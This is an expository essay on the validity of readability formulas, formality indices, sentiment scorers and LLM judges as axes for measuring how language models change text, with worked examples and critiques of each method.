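# Validity of Readability, Sentiment and Formality Scores as Axes for Measuring Model Behaviour

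## Text scores as coordinates for measuring what a model changes

A readability formula scores how hard a text is to read, a sentiment classifier how positive it is, and a formality measure how formal it is. Researchers who evaluate language models use these scores to measure how a model changes a text. They score the text before and after the model has worked on it and treat the difference as the size of the change. Whether the scores are valid for this purpose depends on how much a researcher wants to conclude from them.

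Suppose a user gives a model the sentence "We shut the shop early because it snowed a lot" and asks for a version that is harder to read. The model returns "Heavy snowfall necessitated the early closure of the shop." The new sentence is harder to read, and its Flesch-Kincaid grade, which combines words per sentence and syllables per word into a US school grade, is about 10, compared with about 2 for the original. But it is also more formal, which the user didn't ask for. To report both changes, an evaluator also needs a formality score for each sentence, and needs to know what a difference in either score means.

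A scorer is any automatic procedure that returns such a number, such as a formula that counts syllables, a trained classifier, or an LLM judge (a large language model prompted to rate or compare texts). A scorer becomes an axis when a researcher treats texts as points in a space and uses the score as one coordinate.

### From scores to geometry

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) turned this practice into an explicit geometry. They study steerability, the degree to which a model reliably produces what users with many different goals ask for, and argue that a single success score can hide changes nobody requested. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in March 2026.

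Their goal-space has four axes: reading difficulty (the Flesch-Kincaid grade), formality (the Heylighen-Dewaele index, which depends on the shares of nouns, pronouns, verbs and other word classes), vocabulary diversity, and length in words. The raw scores have very different ranges, so the researchers rescaled each axis to run from 0 to 1. They scored 8,303 texts from news sites, Reddit, novels and television recaps, and set 0 and 1 at the ends of the middle 95% of scores on each axis. Texts beyond either end get 0 or 1. On the difficulty axis, 0 is grade 2.8 and 1 is grade 12.9. On the formality axis, 0 is an index of 40.4 and 1 is 69.1.

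A rewriting task then consists of three points: the source text *s*, the goal *g* that the user requests, and the output *o* that the model reaches. Three metrics compare them, with vertical bars standing for length:

steering error = |g − o|

miscalibration = |part of (g − o) parallel to (g − s)| ÷ |g − s|

orthogonality = |part of (g − o) perpendicular to (g − s)| ÷ |o − s|

Steering error is the straight-line distance between the requested scores and the scores of the model's output. Miscalibration is how far the model fell short of or overshot the requested change, as a share of that change. Orthogonality is the share of the model's movement that was perpendicular to the requested direction. For all three, 0 is best.

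In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate is difficulty and the second is formality. The source text is at (0.3, 0.4). The user requests (0.7, 0.4), which is harder but no more formal, and the model's output is at (0.6, 0.7). In raw units, the source is at grade 5.8, the user wanted grade 9.9, and the output is at grade 8.9. The formality index rose from 51.9 to 60.5.

The output misses the goal by 0.1 on difficulty and 0.3 on formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32. The request was to change difficulty by 0.4 and leave formality unchanged. The model changed difficulty by only 0.3, so the miscalibration is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. It also changed formality by 0.3, which is movement at right angles to the request. The total movement was √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.424, so the orthogonality is 0.3 ÷ 0.424 = 0.71.

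Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the movement the user requested and the movement the model made, which is 45 degrees in the example. It doesn't depend on the size of the movement, so a model that had moved both scores by only 0.03 would also get 0.71. It also ignores whether the model moved toward the request or directly away from it, so a model that made the text easier, against the request, and left formality alone would get a perfect 0. Both failures show up in miscalibration, which is 0.93 for the small movement and above 1 for the reversal, so the two metrics should be used together.

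Orthogonality is also not quite equivalent to a side effect, meaning a change on an axis that the request did not mention. Suppose the user asks for 0.4 more difficulty and 0.4 more formality, and the model adds all of the difficulty but none of the formality. Orthogonality is again 0.71, even though no unmentioned axis has changed, because the text moved along the difficulty axis instead of the requested diagonal. This matters for interpreting the published results because the goals in the main test by Chang and colleagues (64 source texts with 32 goals each) involve changes on three of the four axes at once.

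A template gives the model each goal in words, such as "make this more formal", rather than as coordinates. It adds "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. When the researchers report results, they sort requested and achieved changes into the same bins so that a model isn't penalized for the vagueness of "slightly". The worked example omits this binning. The researchers found pervasive side effects in every model family they tested.

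They prefer formulas to trained scorers because formulas are deterministic and open to audit. With a trained scorer, an apparent steering error might be the scorer's own mistake. They call the choice "illustrative, not normative" and allow for well-validated trained scorers in place of the formulas. The argument deals with only part of the risk, because a deterministic formula can still give a text the same wrong score every time.

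### Other uses, and an alternative without scorers

Few other studies plot scores as coordinates, but many make a similar before-and-after comparison. Much of this work is on steering, which means getting a model to change an attribute of its output by prompting, training or altering its internal activations. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) adds a steering vector, a direction computed from contrasting example texts, to a model's activations while it writes summaries. The paper scores the summaries' sentiment with a word-list method and a trained classifier, and their readability with trained regression models. It then uses the same scorers to check for changes in untargeted attributes. Researchers in style transfer, the task of rewriting a text in another style while keeping its content, use classifiers in much the same way.

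Recent benchmarks rely on LLM judges. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark for language features, sentiment and personality. A judge rates each output from 0 to 4 on the target concept, instruction-following and fluency, and the three ratings are combined in a harmonic mean. Xu, Xu and colleagues warn that such scores are "approximate signals rather than definitive ground truth". In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have a judge rate the target concept from 0 to 2. They define a side effect as the difference between the unsteered and the steered model on the same prompts, across measures of fluency, task ability and safety. One of their steering methods raised the concept score by 1.30 points, with an average normalized side effect of 0.12.

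Another approach has people judge the distance between texts. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) had a model restyle a news headline, then gave a participant who had seen the result five attempts to get the same model to reproduce it. Participants could not use words that appeared only in the goal headline. Other people then rated how satisfied they would be with the outcome. Across five language models, the raters were very satisfied 17% of the time.

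In this design people judge the text directly, so the results do not depend on what a readability score means. However, a low satisfaction rating does not show whether the headline was too formal, too long or too gloomy, and every new model needs a new round of participants and raters. The ratings also reflect the participants' skill at writing prompts as well as the model's behaviour, a problem Chang and colleagues avoid by using fixed templates. Scorers cost little to run and measure attributes separately, but these advantages matter only if each score reflects the attribute it is named after.

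### Construct validity and the two usual correlations

Psychologists call that condition construct validity. In the classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argue that the issue arises whenever a test is supposed to measure an attribute for which no fully adequate criterion exists. Their example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. The correlation by itself needs no interpretation, but if someone offers it as evidence that the test measures proneness to anxiety, another person could object that it might measure academic ambition instead. Only a pattern of further results can decide between these interpretations, including correlations with other signs of anxiety and the absence of correlations with things like vocational aims.

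*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies construct validity to language models, defining it as the degree to which a benchmark score gives evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. One sign of construct validity is that the score correlates with measures of similar phenomena but not with measures of different ones. A formality score that rose and fell with text length would not meet the second condition. The paper's 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity.

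Defining difficulty as the Flesch-Kincaid grade would avoid the issue, but it does not suit steerability studies, because the model receives its request in ordinary language. If a user asks for something harder to read and the model answers with a denser argument in short, plain words, the model may have done exactly what the user wanted even though the grade does not change.

A scorer can be valid even when it disagrees with human opinion. Cronbach and Meehl give the thermometer as an example. People first trusted it because its readings roughly matched how hot things felt. They later trusted it over their own sense of heat because it gave more regular results and a theory of heat explained why. A readability formula could in principle also come to be trusted over human judgment, but it would need the same kind of evidence.

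Most of the evidence about text scorers consists of two kinds of correlation, both of which run from −1 to 1. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Kendall's tau uses only order. It is the number of pairs of texts that both measures put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties and a share *p* of the pairs agrees, then tau = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the share in agreement is (tau + 1)/2. A tau of 0 therefore means 50% agreement, the level expected by chance.

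Chang and colleagues report tau between the scorers for their own axes and the judgements of a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model decided whether a source text or its rewrite was harder, more formal, more diverse in vocabulary and more verbose. Tau was 0.46 for difficulty and 0.47 for formality, or about 73% agreement in each case, and 0.34 for vocabulary, or 67%.

The figure for length is 0.68, or 84%, meaning the judge disagreed with word count on roughly one pair in six, even though word count is a nearly ideal measure of length. Either the judge makes mistakes or "verbose" does not quite mean "long". Some of the disagreement on the other axes may also have little to do with the scorers, and the check is too imprecise to settle how good they are.

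### Four claims that an axis may have to support

How much validity a score needs depends on the conclusion. The least demanding claim is that the higher-scoring of two texts is the harder or more formal one. That is enough to conclude that a model made a text both harder and more formal. The comparison with Llama-3.1-8B bears only on this claim, since it uses only the direction of each change. All three metrics use distances, so correct ordering is not enough for any of them.

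Even when a request concerns a single axis, miscalibration is meaningful only if equal differences in score represent equal changes in the attribute. In the worked example, 0.25 means that the model covered three quarters of the way from 0.3 to 0.7, but this describes the text only if a step of 0.1 is the same change in difficulty everywhere on the axis. A second scorer that returned the square of the first one's scores would put all texts in the same order, but the source would be at 0.09, the goal at 0.49 and the output at 0.36, and miscalibration would rise from 0.25 to 0.33. The usual correlations would barely reveal this difference, since tau between the two scorers is exactly 1 and r is 0.97 for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1.

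Word count is a real measure with the same problem. It orders texts correctly by length, but equal differences in word count do not match what a reader would call equal changes. On the length axis of Chang and colleagues, "slightly longer" allows an increase of up to 0.2, or 286 words, for every source text. That description fits when the source has 1,000 words, but a 100-word source could become nearly four times as long and still count as "slightly longer".

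Some studies need a scale with a true zero. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) has GPT-4o rate the emotional intensity of steered text from 0 to 100 and reports relative gains over the unsteered baseline. A rise from 20 to 40 is a doubling only if 0 on the judge's scale means no emotion.

Steering error and orthogonality combine distances from different axes, so they also need comparable units. In the rescaled goal-space, 0.1 corresponds to 1.0 school grade on one axis and 2.9 points of the formality index on the other, only because of how widely the 8,303 texts happened to spread on each. If those texts had been twice as varied in formality, the same output in the worked example would have had a formality change of 0.15 instead of 0.3, a steering error of 0.18 instead of 0.32, and an orthogonality of 0.45 instead of 0.71.

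Miscalibration would stay at 0.25 there, because the request involves difficulty alone. Rescaling can change it when a request covers several axes. For the model that delivered all of the difficulty and none of the formality, the same rescaling would cut miscalibration from 0.5 to 0.2.

Composite scores, such as the harmonic mean used by Xu and colleagues and the average side-effect cost used by Yang and colleagues, rest on the same assumption. Even matching the numerical ranges, which is the easy part of the problem, takes care. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) compares human emotion ratings from 0 to 7 with classifier scores from 0 to 1, and human comprehensibility ratings from 0 to 7 with predicted scores from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

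The most demanding claim is that the axes can move independently, so that a text can become harder to read without its formality score changing. Orthogonality can be computed without this claim, but attributing the result to the model depends on it. If English has few ways to raise one score without changing the other, then the result of 0.71 reflects the language or the two formulas at least as much as the model. Steering error has the same weakness, since a model cannot reach (0.7, 0.4) if no acceptable rewrite of the source has those scores.

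Chang and colleagues assume that every request is feasible. They acknowledge that their axes may be correlated in models' training text, but argue that each is "independently manipulable in theory", because the Flesch-Kincaid grade depends on syllables and sentence length while the Heylighen-Dewaele index depends on word classes. The formulas do count different things, but a single edit can change both scores. Changing "shut" to "closure" in the sentence about the snow added a syllable and replaced a verb with a noun.

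## How readability, formality and sentiment scores are computed

### The Flesch-Kincaid grade

To compute a Flesch-Kincaid grade, a program counts the words, sentences and syllables in a text and combines them:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A text of 100 words, 5 sentences and 150 syllables has 20 words per sentence, which contributes 0.39 × 20 = 7.8, and 1.5 syllables per word, which contributes 11.8 × 1.5 = 17.7. Subtracting 15.59 from the total of 25.5 gives a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 9.9. One more word per sentence would add 0.39 of a grade, and ten more syllables in the same 100 words would add 1.18 grades.

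The rewrite of the snow sentence was one word shorter than the original, which lowered its grade by 0.4. Its average word grew from 1.2 to 1.9 syllables, which raised the grade by 8.1. Most of that rise came from the word "necessitated". Replacing it with "caused" would lower the rewrite's grade from 10.2 to 5.0. In a 300-word text, the same substitution would change the grade by less than 0.2, so a single sentence's grade is much less stable than a page's.

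Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, trace the formula back to Rudolf Flesch's doctoral dissertation of 1943. Flesch's yardstick was a set of American reading lessons, the McCall-Crabbs Standard Test Lessons, with 376 passages and eight comprehension questions on each, for children in grades 3 to 7. He looked for a formula that would predict the grade of the children who could answer at least 75% of the questions on a passage. His first version used sentence length, the number of affixes and the number of references to people. In 1948 he replaced it with the Reading Ease score, which he fitted to the same lessons:

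Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A higher Reading Ease score means an easier text, and a table converts the score into a school grade. Carlson points out in *Clozing the Readability Gap* that Flesch's formula rests on reading norms from 1925, which describe children who went to school a century ago.

The constants in the grade formula come from the US Navy, whose manuals were too hard for many recruits. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, tested 531 enlisted personnel, most of whom had recently graduated from high school. Each person took the comprehension part of a standard reading test, which gave them a reading grade, and then worked through nine of 18 passages from training manuals, on subjects such as welding, laundry and when to salute. The passages averaged 170 words. The researchers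 had deleted every fifth word, and participants had to supply the exact missing words, a procedure known as a cloze test.

Each passage's measured grade was the reading grade at which half of the recruits restored at least 35% of the missing words. The 35% threshold came from earlier research, which had found that a cloze score of 35 to 40% is comparable to 75% on multiple-choice questions. The measured grades ran from 5.5 to 16.3. Kincaid and colleagues then used multiple regression to find the two multipliers and the constant that make the sum of the squared differences between the formula's grades and the measured grades as small as possible. A Flesch-Kincaid grade of 9.9 therefore predicts that half of the Navy recruits who read at grade 9.9 would restore at least 35% of the missing words.

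Kincaid and colleagues write that readability formulas are accurate to within one grade level, but their new formula came within one grade of the measured value for only 5 of the 18 passages. Its average error was 2.1 grades, even though its constants were derived from these same passages. Five passages had measured grades between 16.0 and 16.3, but the formula gave them grades from 11.8 to 16.7. Some of the error may come from the measurements, because the reading test's grades stopped at about 16 and very hard passages would have bunched together there.

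The Navy data also increased the weight of sentence length relative to syllables, making it almost three times as high in the grade formula as in Reading Ease. This can reverse the order of two texts. A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a Reading Ease of 59.6 and a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 9.9. One with 10 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word has a Reading Ease of 52.9 and a grade of 8.4, so it is harder than the first text by Reading Ease but easier by grade.

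The best weights seem to depend on the readers and the texts. An earlier Army study found that sentence length added almost nothing when predicting comprehension, but in the Navy study it added a good deal. For a related formula that counts one-syllable words, including sentence length raised the share of variance explained from 41.6% to 57.6%.

The difficulty axis in the goal-space of Chang and colleagues starts at grade 2.8. The easiest Navy passage used to derive the formula had a measured grade of 5.5, so the bottom 27% of the axis lies below the formula's data. Flesch's conversion table had a slightly different slope for the seventh grade and below. Kincaid and colleagues knew this but disregarded it because most Navy reading material was above that level.

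The grade depends only on the length of words and sentences. Shuffling the sentences, or the words within them, leaves it unchanged. "Quark" counts as an easier word than "grandmother". The formula ignores whether the reader knows the subject, whether the argument is coherent, and whether "it" has a clear referent. Splitting a sentence with a full stop lowers the grade even if the result is nonsense. Kincaid and colleagues expected repeated long technical terms to make the grade overstate the difficulty of Navy manuals for technicians who used those terms every day. Tanprasert and Kauchak add that people wrote all the passages used to develop the formula, presumably with few errors, and that text from an automated system may contain more.

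### Formulas with other counts

Edgar Dale and Jeanne Chall published a formula in 1948 that replaces syllables with familiarity:

grade score = 0.1579 × (percentage of unfamiliar words) + 0.0496 × (words ÷ sentences) + 3.6365

The Dale-Chall formula treats a word as unfamiliar if it does not appear on a list of about 3,000 words that most American fourth-graders knew. "Grandmother" is on the list and "quark" is not, so the formula classifies both correctly. Dale and Chall fitted it to the same McCall-Crabbs lessons that Flesch used. It cannot distinguish a moderately rare word from an extremely rare one, or the common meaning of a listed word from a technical one, such as "field" in a physics textbook. A list also becomes outdated as vocabulary changes.

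Meri Coleman and T. L. Liau wanted a formula that a machine could apply without having to recognise syllables. Their version, from 1975, counts letters:

grade = 0.0588 × (letters per 100 words) − 0.296 × (sentences per 100 words) − 15.8

Coleman and Liau fitted their formula to the cloze scores of college students. It has much the same limitations as the Flesch-Kincaid grade, since long words tend to have both more letters and more syllables, but the two formulas can give different sizes for the same change. Rewriting the sentence about the snow raises its Coleman-Liau grade by 9.9, from 3.0 to 12.9, and its Flesch-Kincaid grade by 7.7, although both scores are called grades.

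### The Heylighen-Dewaele index

Heylighen and Dewaele (1999), in *Formality of Language*, based their index on a theory of formality instead of test results. They distinguish surface formality, which is attention to form for the sake of convention, as in a ceremony, from deep formality, which is the avoidance of ambiguity by being precise and relying less on context. Their index is meant to measure deep formality, which they consider more fundamental.

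Their example of reliance on context is "I'll see him tomorrow". To understand it fully, a listener has to know who is speaking, who "him" refers to and what day it is. "Karen Jones will see John Smith on October 13, 1999" conveys the same thing to a stranger. This version is longer and replaces "I", "him" and "tomorrow" with names and a date.

Linguists call words of this second type deictic, meaning that their reference depends on the situation. Measuring how deictic each word is would take a great deal of work, so Heylighen and Dewaele sort whole word classes instead. Pronouns, adverbs and interjections go into the deictic group. So do verbs, because their tense points to a time and their inflection to a subject. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles make up the non-deictic group. Conjunctions belong to neither. The index is

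index = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) ÷ 2

where each term is a percentage of all the words in the text. Suppose the non-deictic classes make up 53% of a text and the deictic classes 31%, with conjunctions and other words accounting for the remaining 16%. The index is then (53 − 31 + 100) ÷ 2 = 61. Adding 100 and halving keeps the result between 0 and 100, and a text with equal shares of the two groups gets 50. In a text of 100 words, replacing one pronoun with one noun raises the index by 1.

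Implementations differ in small ways that affect the score. The *formality* package divides by the number of words in the two groups rather than by all words, which would raise the 61 to 63. A program also has to assign each word to a class, usually with a part-of-speech tagger, which is a trained model in most current software. In "We shut the shop early because it snowed a lot", the index is 45 if "a lot" counts as an article and a noun, and 25 if it counts as two adverbs. Anyone can fully audit the formula, as Chang and colleagues wanted, but they may not be able to do the same for the tagger.

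Unlike the readability formulas, the index has no fitted constants, and each word class counts for or against formality with the same weight. Heylighen and Dewaele checked the index by comparing genres. In Dutch, with about 120,000 words per genre, novels scored 52, family magazines 58, scientific texts 66 and newspapers 68, while the speech of people without an academic degree scored 40. In English, the available counts lacked articles and interjections. On this reduced index, conversations scored 38, imaginative writing 47 and informational writing 61. Telephone speech scored 36, slightly lower than speech between people in the same room, although the theory predicts that it should be more formal because the speakers share less context.

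Further support comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few combined variables that account for most of the differences between samples. In Dewaele's recordings of students speaking French as a foreign language, the strongest factor set nouns, prepositions, articles and adjectives against pronouns, verbs and adverbs, and explained over half of the variation. This is good evidence that the word classes vary together, but it doesn't settle what to call the shared dimension. The linguist Douglas Biber found a very similar factor in English and named it "involved versus informational production". Heylighen and Dewaele later used another name, "contextuality", in the title of *Variation in the contextuality of language* (2002).

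The name matters because a user who asks a model to be "more formal" may well mean surface formality, which the index largely doesn't measure. "The cops nabbed the guy in the pub" and "The officers apprehended the man in the tavern" both score 87.5 because they have the same word classes in the same order. Slang, capital letters, politeness and spelling are not part of the calculation. In Dewaele's studies of students speaking French, men scored higher than women on the index in informal conversation (45 against 39), but they also dropped the negative particle "ne" more often, which is a mark of casual speech.

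The index also misses some of the deep formality it is meant to measure. Heylighen and Dewaele illustrate their theory with "They destroyed a building", which becomes more formal as "A building was destroyed" and more formal still as "The destruction of a building". The index scores for these are 50, 50 and 100. The passive scores no higher than the active because it removes a pronoun but adds an auxiliary verb. Heylighen and Dewaele acknowledge another problem, which is that vague nouns such as "thing" count as formal simply because they are nouns.

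Such exceptions should matter less in longer texts. Heylighen and Dewaele estimate that a sample needs a few hundred words for the index to be minimally reliable, and they recommend using single-sentence scores only as illustrations. They also restrict comparisons to texts in the same language. Even for long texts, their evidence concerns differences between genres, which vary in topic, audience and purpose together. A model that rewrites a text keeps the topic fixed, so the genre averages are not direct evidence that the index tracks the smaller change a rewrite makes.

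### Formality classifiers and regressors

Trained scorers learn what counts as formal from human judgements. Pavlick and Tetreault (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Formality in Online Communication*, studied how people perceive formality in four genres and used the results to build a statistical model that predicts it. The ratings run from −3 (very informal) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (very formal). A regressor learns to predict the rating itself, while a classifier learns only to separate formal from informal texts and returns the probability that a text is formal.

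Many formality classifiers are trained on GYAFC, Grammarly's Yahoo Answers Formality Corpus. Rao and Tetreault (2018), in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, took sentences from the question-and-answer site Yahoo Answers and removed questions, sentences with web links, and sentences shorter than 5 words or longer than 25. They used a formality model trained on the Pavlick-Tetreault ratings to pick out informal sentences about entertainment and relationships. Crowd workers then rewrote each sentence more formally. One worker changed "Gotta see both sides of the story" to "You have to consider both sides of the story". The corpus contains about 110,000 such pairs, and the originals can be used as informal training examples and the rewrites as formal ones.

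When Rao and Tetreault examined 50 rewrites from each subject area, they found phrasal paraphrases in 47%, changes to capitalisation in 46% and changes to punctuation in 40%. Workers expanded contractions in 12%. A classifier that learns to separate the originals from the rewrites can therefore classify many of them correctly from capital letters and full stops. The Heylighen-Dewaele index ignores capitalisation and punctuation. Suppose a model changes "i like this screen, it's just the right size..." into "I like this screen, it is just the right size." Once a program has split "it's" into two words, both versions contain the same words, so their index is identical. A classifier trained on GYAFC would treat the same edit as a typical change from informal to formal.

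The formal rewrites in this corpus are also only modestly formal. Rao and Tetreault estimated that rewriting raised average formality from −1.06 to 0.12, barely above neutral on a scale from −3 to +3. They used their own model, which they had retrained on new ratings because the original model did poorly on these sentences. The rewrites are mostly tidy forum answers, much less formal than contracts or court judgements.

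Lai, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer*, built three scorers from BERT, a neural network that Google had trained on a large body of text. The first was a classifier trained on GYAFC, and the second was a regressor trained on the Pavlick-Tetreault ratings. The third was a classifier trained on the same ratings, with sentences rated up to +1 labelled informal and those rated higher labelled formal. The GYAFC classifier labelled 94.4% of test sentences correctly, compared with 58.6% for the other classifier. The obvious differences in spelling and punctuation between GYAFC's originals and rewrites may explain part of this gap.

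The choice of cutoff also determines what counts as "formal". Lai and colleagues trained their classifier on ratings divided at +1, while Rao and Tetreault used a cutoff of 0 when they sorted Yahoo Answers. A sentence rated +0.5 is therefore informal under the first cutoff and formal under the second. A regressor needs no cutoff because it learns from the ratings directly. Even so, more than 80% of the style transfer papers in a survey by Lai and colleagues used a classifier.

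The features a trained scorer leaves out are harder to identify than those a formula leaves out, because nobody chose the scorer's features by hand, but the training data sets some limits. GYAFC contains no questions, paragraphs, or legal or academic prose, and no text whose formality depends on how one sentence follows from another. A classifier trained on it will still score such texts, but the score may not mean what it does for a forum answer.

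### Sentiment from word lists: VADER

The simplest sentiment scorers look up each word in a list of positive and negative words and add up the values. VADER, a widely used example, also applies some extra rules. To build its list, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) collected over 9,000 words, emoticons, abbreviations and slang terms, and had ten people rate each from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They kept the terms with a non-zero average and reasonable agreement among raters, about 7,500 of them. "Okay" has a value of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. They asked raters to choose the value they thought most other people would choose, which reduced the spread of the ratings without much effect on the averages.

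To find the rules, two experts studied 800 tweets and identified five cues that change the strength or direction of a sentiment: exclamation marks, capital letters, degree words such as "extremely", the word "but", and negation. Hutto and Gilbert then wrote variants of 30 tweets that differed only in cues such as punctuation, capitals or a degree word, and had 30 people rate them among hundreds of other tweets. Writing a word in capitals strengthened the sentiment by 0.733 points on average, and adding a degree word by 0.293.

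The version of VADER in the Natural Language Toolkit, a popular programming library, shows how these figures enter the score. In Hutto, Klein and colleagues' *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, the program takes the listed value of each word and adjusts it for the three words before it. "Very" adds 0.293 to a positive word, and slightly less if it stands further away. "Slightly" subtracts the same amount. A negation multiplies the value by −0.74, so that "not good" is negative but weaker than "good" is positive. If the text contains "but", the program halves the values before it and increases those after it by half. Each exclamation mark, up to a maximum of four, adds 0.292 to the strength of the total. Finally, the program squashes the total *s* into the range from −1 to 1:

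score = *s* ÷ √(*s*² + 15)

| Text | Adjusted total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The food is good | 1.90 | 0.44 |
| The food is very good | 1.90 + 0.293 = 2.19 | 0.49 |
| The food is great | 3.10 | 0.62 |
| The food is not good | −0.74 × 1.90 = −1.41 | −0.34 |
| The food is not very good | −0.74 × 2.19 = −1.62 | −0.39 |
| The food is good but the service is horrible | 0.5 × 1.90 − 1.5 × 2.50 = −2.80 | −0.59 |

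Most of these scores are in a sensible order. The exception is "not very good", which scores as more negative than "not good", although most English speakers would probably use it as the milder criticism. This happens because the program strengthens "good" first and then reverses the stronger value.

Because of the squashing step, the same word can change the score by different amounts in different texts. Raising the total from 0 to 1 raises the score by 0.25, but raising it from 5 to 6 raises the score by only 0.05. The program also does not divide the total by the length of the text. A restaurant review that calls ten dishes "okay" has a total of 9.0 and a score of 0.92, far above the 0.62 for a review that only calls the food great. If a model makes a mildly positive text longer, its VADER score will tend to rise even if the tone stays the same.

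VADER's code also appears to contain a mistake. It locates each word by searching for its first occurrence, so when a word appears twice, the second use is scored with the modifiers of the first. "The food is not good but the service is good" should get 0.48 under VADER's rules, but the program treats both uses of "good" as negated and returns −0.59. Because the code is public, users can correct such an error, but they have to read the code to find it.

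To convert scores into labels, Hutto and Gilbert set the boundaries of neutral at −0.05 and 0.05. vaderSentiment's documentation, *About the Scoring*, sets them at −0.5 and 0.5. "The food is good" is positive under the first convention and neutral under the second.

VADER's word values come from ratings of words in isolation, and the size of the adjustments its rules make comes from tweets. It misses any sentiment expressed without words on its list. *Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2020) gives the example "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off", which expresses frustration without an overtly negative word. Word lists also have trouble with sarcasm and with words that have several senses, such as "hug", which conveys affection when a mother hugs her daughter but not when a pipeline hugs the border.

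Mohammad also asks whose sentiment a score describes, a question that affects every sentiment scorer. If a newsreader announces that a war has created a refugee crisis, the event is negative, but the newsreader may express no feeling about it. A model that rewrites the announcement in a warmer tone cannot remove the war and the refugees without changing the facts. An evaluator who wants to measure tone needs a scorer that separates it from the subject, which adding up word scores does not do.

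### From text to probability

Most current sentiment and formality classifiers are transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT and today's language models. The calculation has four steps:

1. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each token.
2. The layers of the network repeatedly update each vector using the others. After this, the vector for "good" in "not good" differs from the vector for "good" in "very good", so the classifier needs no separate rule for negation.
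3. The network produces a single vector *h* for the whole text. A final layer multiplies each of its numbers by a weight, adds the results, and adds a constant: *z* = *w* · *h* + *b*. The result *z* is the logit, which can be any positive or negative number.
4. A squashing function turns the logit into a probability: *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)).

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, 4 gives 0.98 and 6 gives 0.998. Some classifiers compute one logit for "positive" and another for "negative". If those are the only two classes, the probability of "positive" is computed the same way, with *z* equal to the positive logit minus the negative one.

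The weights come from training on labelled examples. For each example, training computes a penalty, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty. The penalty is 0.13 when *p* is 0.88 and 0.02 when *p* is 0.98.

The labels do not record how strong the sentiment is. Suppose the training data include "The food was good" and "This was the best meal of my life", both labelled positive. For each sentence, the penalty falls as the predicted probability of a positive label approaches 1, so the classifier is not rewarded for giving the first a lower probability merely because its praise is fainter. Training rewards probabilities that match how often similar texts were labelled positive. An output of 0.9 ideally means that nine out of ten such texts are positive, so it expresses confidence rather than how positive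 any of them is.

A classifier's confidence does not always match the strength of the sentiment. A review by someone who loved the food and hated the service may get 0.5, and so may a review by someone with no strong feelings about either. A short sentence of mild but unmistakable approval may get 0.99. Confidence and strength are still somewhat related, because faint praise is often harder to classify than strong praise. The probability may therefore rise with strength across part of the range, but it has little room to rise once the classifier is nearly certain. An evaluator can convert the probability back into the logit (log-odds), which removes the crowding near 0 and 1 but still measures confidence.

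The same applies to formality. A classifier trained on GYAFC has learned to give high probabilities to neat, complete sentences from a forum. If it gives such a sentence 0.99, it can barely score a treaty higher. A regressor trained on ratings from −3 to +3 does not have this problem by design, because ratings of 1 and 3 are different training targets.

The probability also depends on details of training unrelated to the text. Doubling every logit would raise a probability of 0.88 to 0.98, but every text would stay on the same side of 0.5, so the classifier's accuracy would not change. Two classifiers can therefore assign the same label to every text but give different sizes for the same change in sentiment.

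As with formality, the training data restrict what a sentiment classifier can measure. One common source is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences and phrases from film reviews. Its two-class version leaves out the neutral examples, so a classifier trained on it still scores neutral texts, such as weather reports and instruction manuals, on a scale from negative to positive. Length is also limited. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and many programs cut off the rest of a longer text, so changes there don't affect its score.

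### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs only a prompt that describes the attribute, not a word list or training on labelled examples. The model generates an answer, and a program extracts a rating or a choice between two texts from it. Some evaluators instead average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, which gives a finer scale than whole numbers.

When a language model is prompted to score text, the prompt defines the attribute, as the training data does for a trained classifier. The response to a prompt for the "more formal" of two texts depends on the model's associations with that phrase, which may include deep formality, surface formality and politeness in unknown proportions. A more detailed prompt can narrow this down, for example with an instruction to disregard punctuation, but any change to the wording or the model produces a slightly different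 scorer.

A language model judge processes the whole text, so it can in principle respond to features that formulas leave out, such as sarcasm, the difficulty of an argument or the relationship between a rewrite and its source. For example, before computing their metrics, Chang and colleagues had a language model flag refusals, repetitive loops and rewrites unrelated to the source text, then reviewed the flagged outputs by hand. They removed no more than 6 of the 2,048 outputs in any test. Readability formulas can't detect that a rewrite is on the wrong subject, so a fluent one could have had perfect scores for difficulty and formality.

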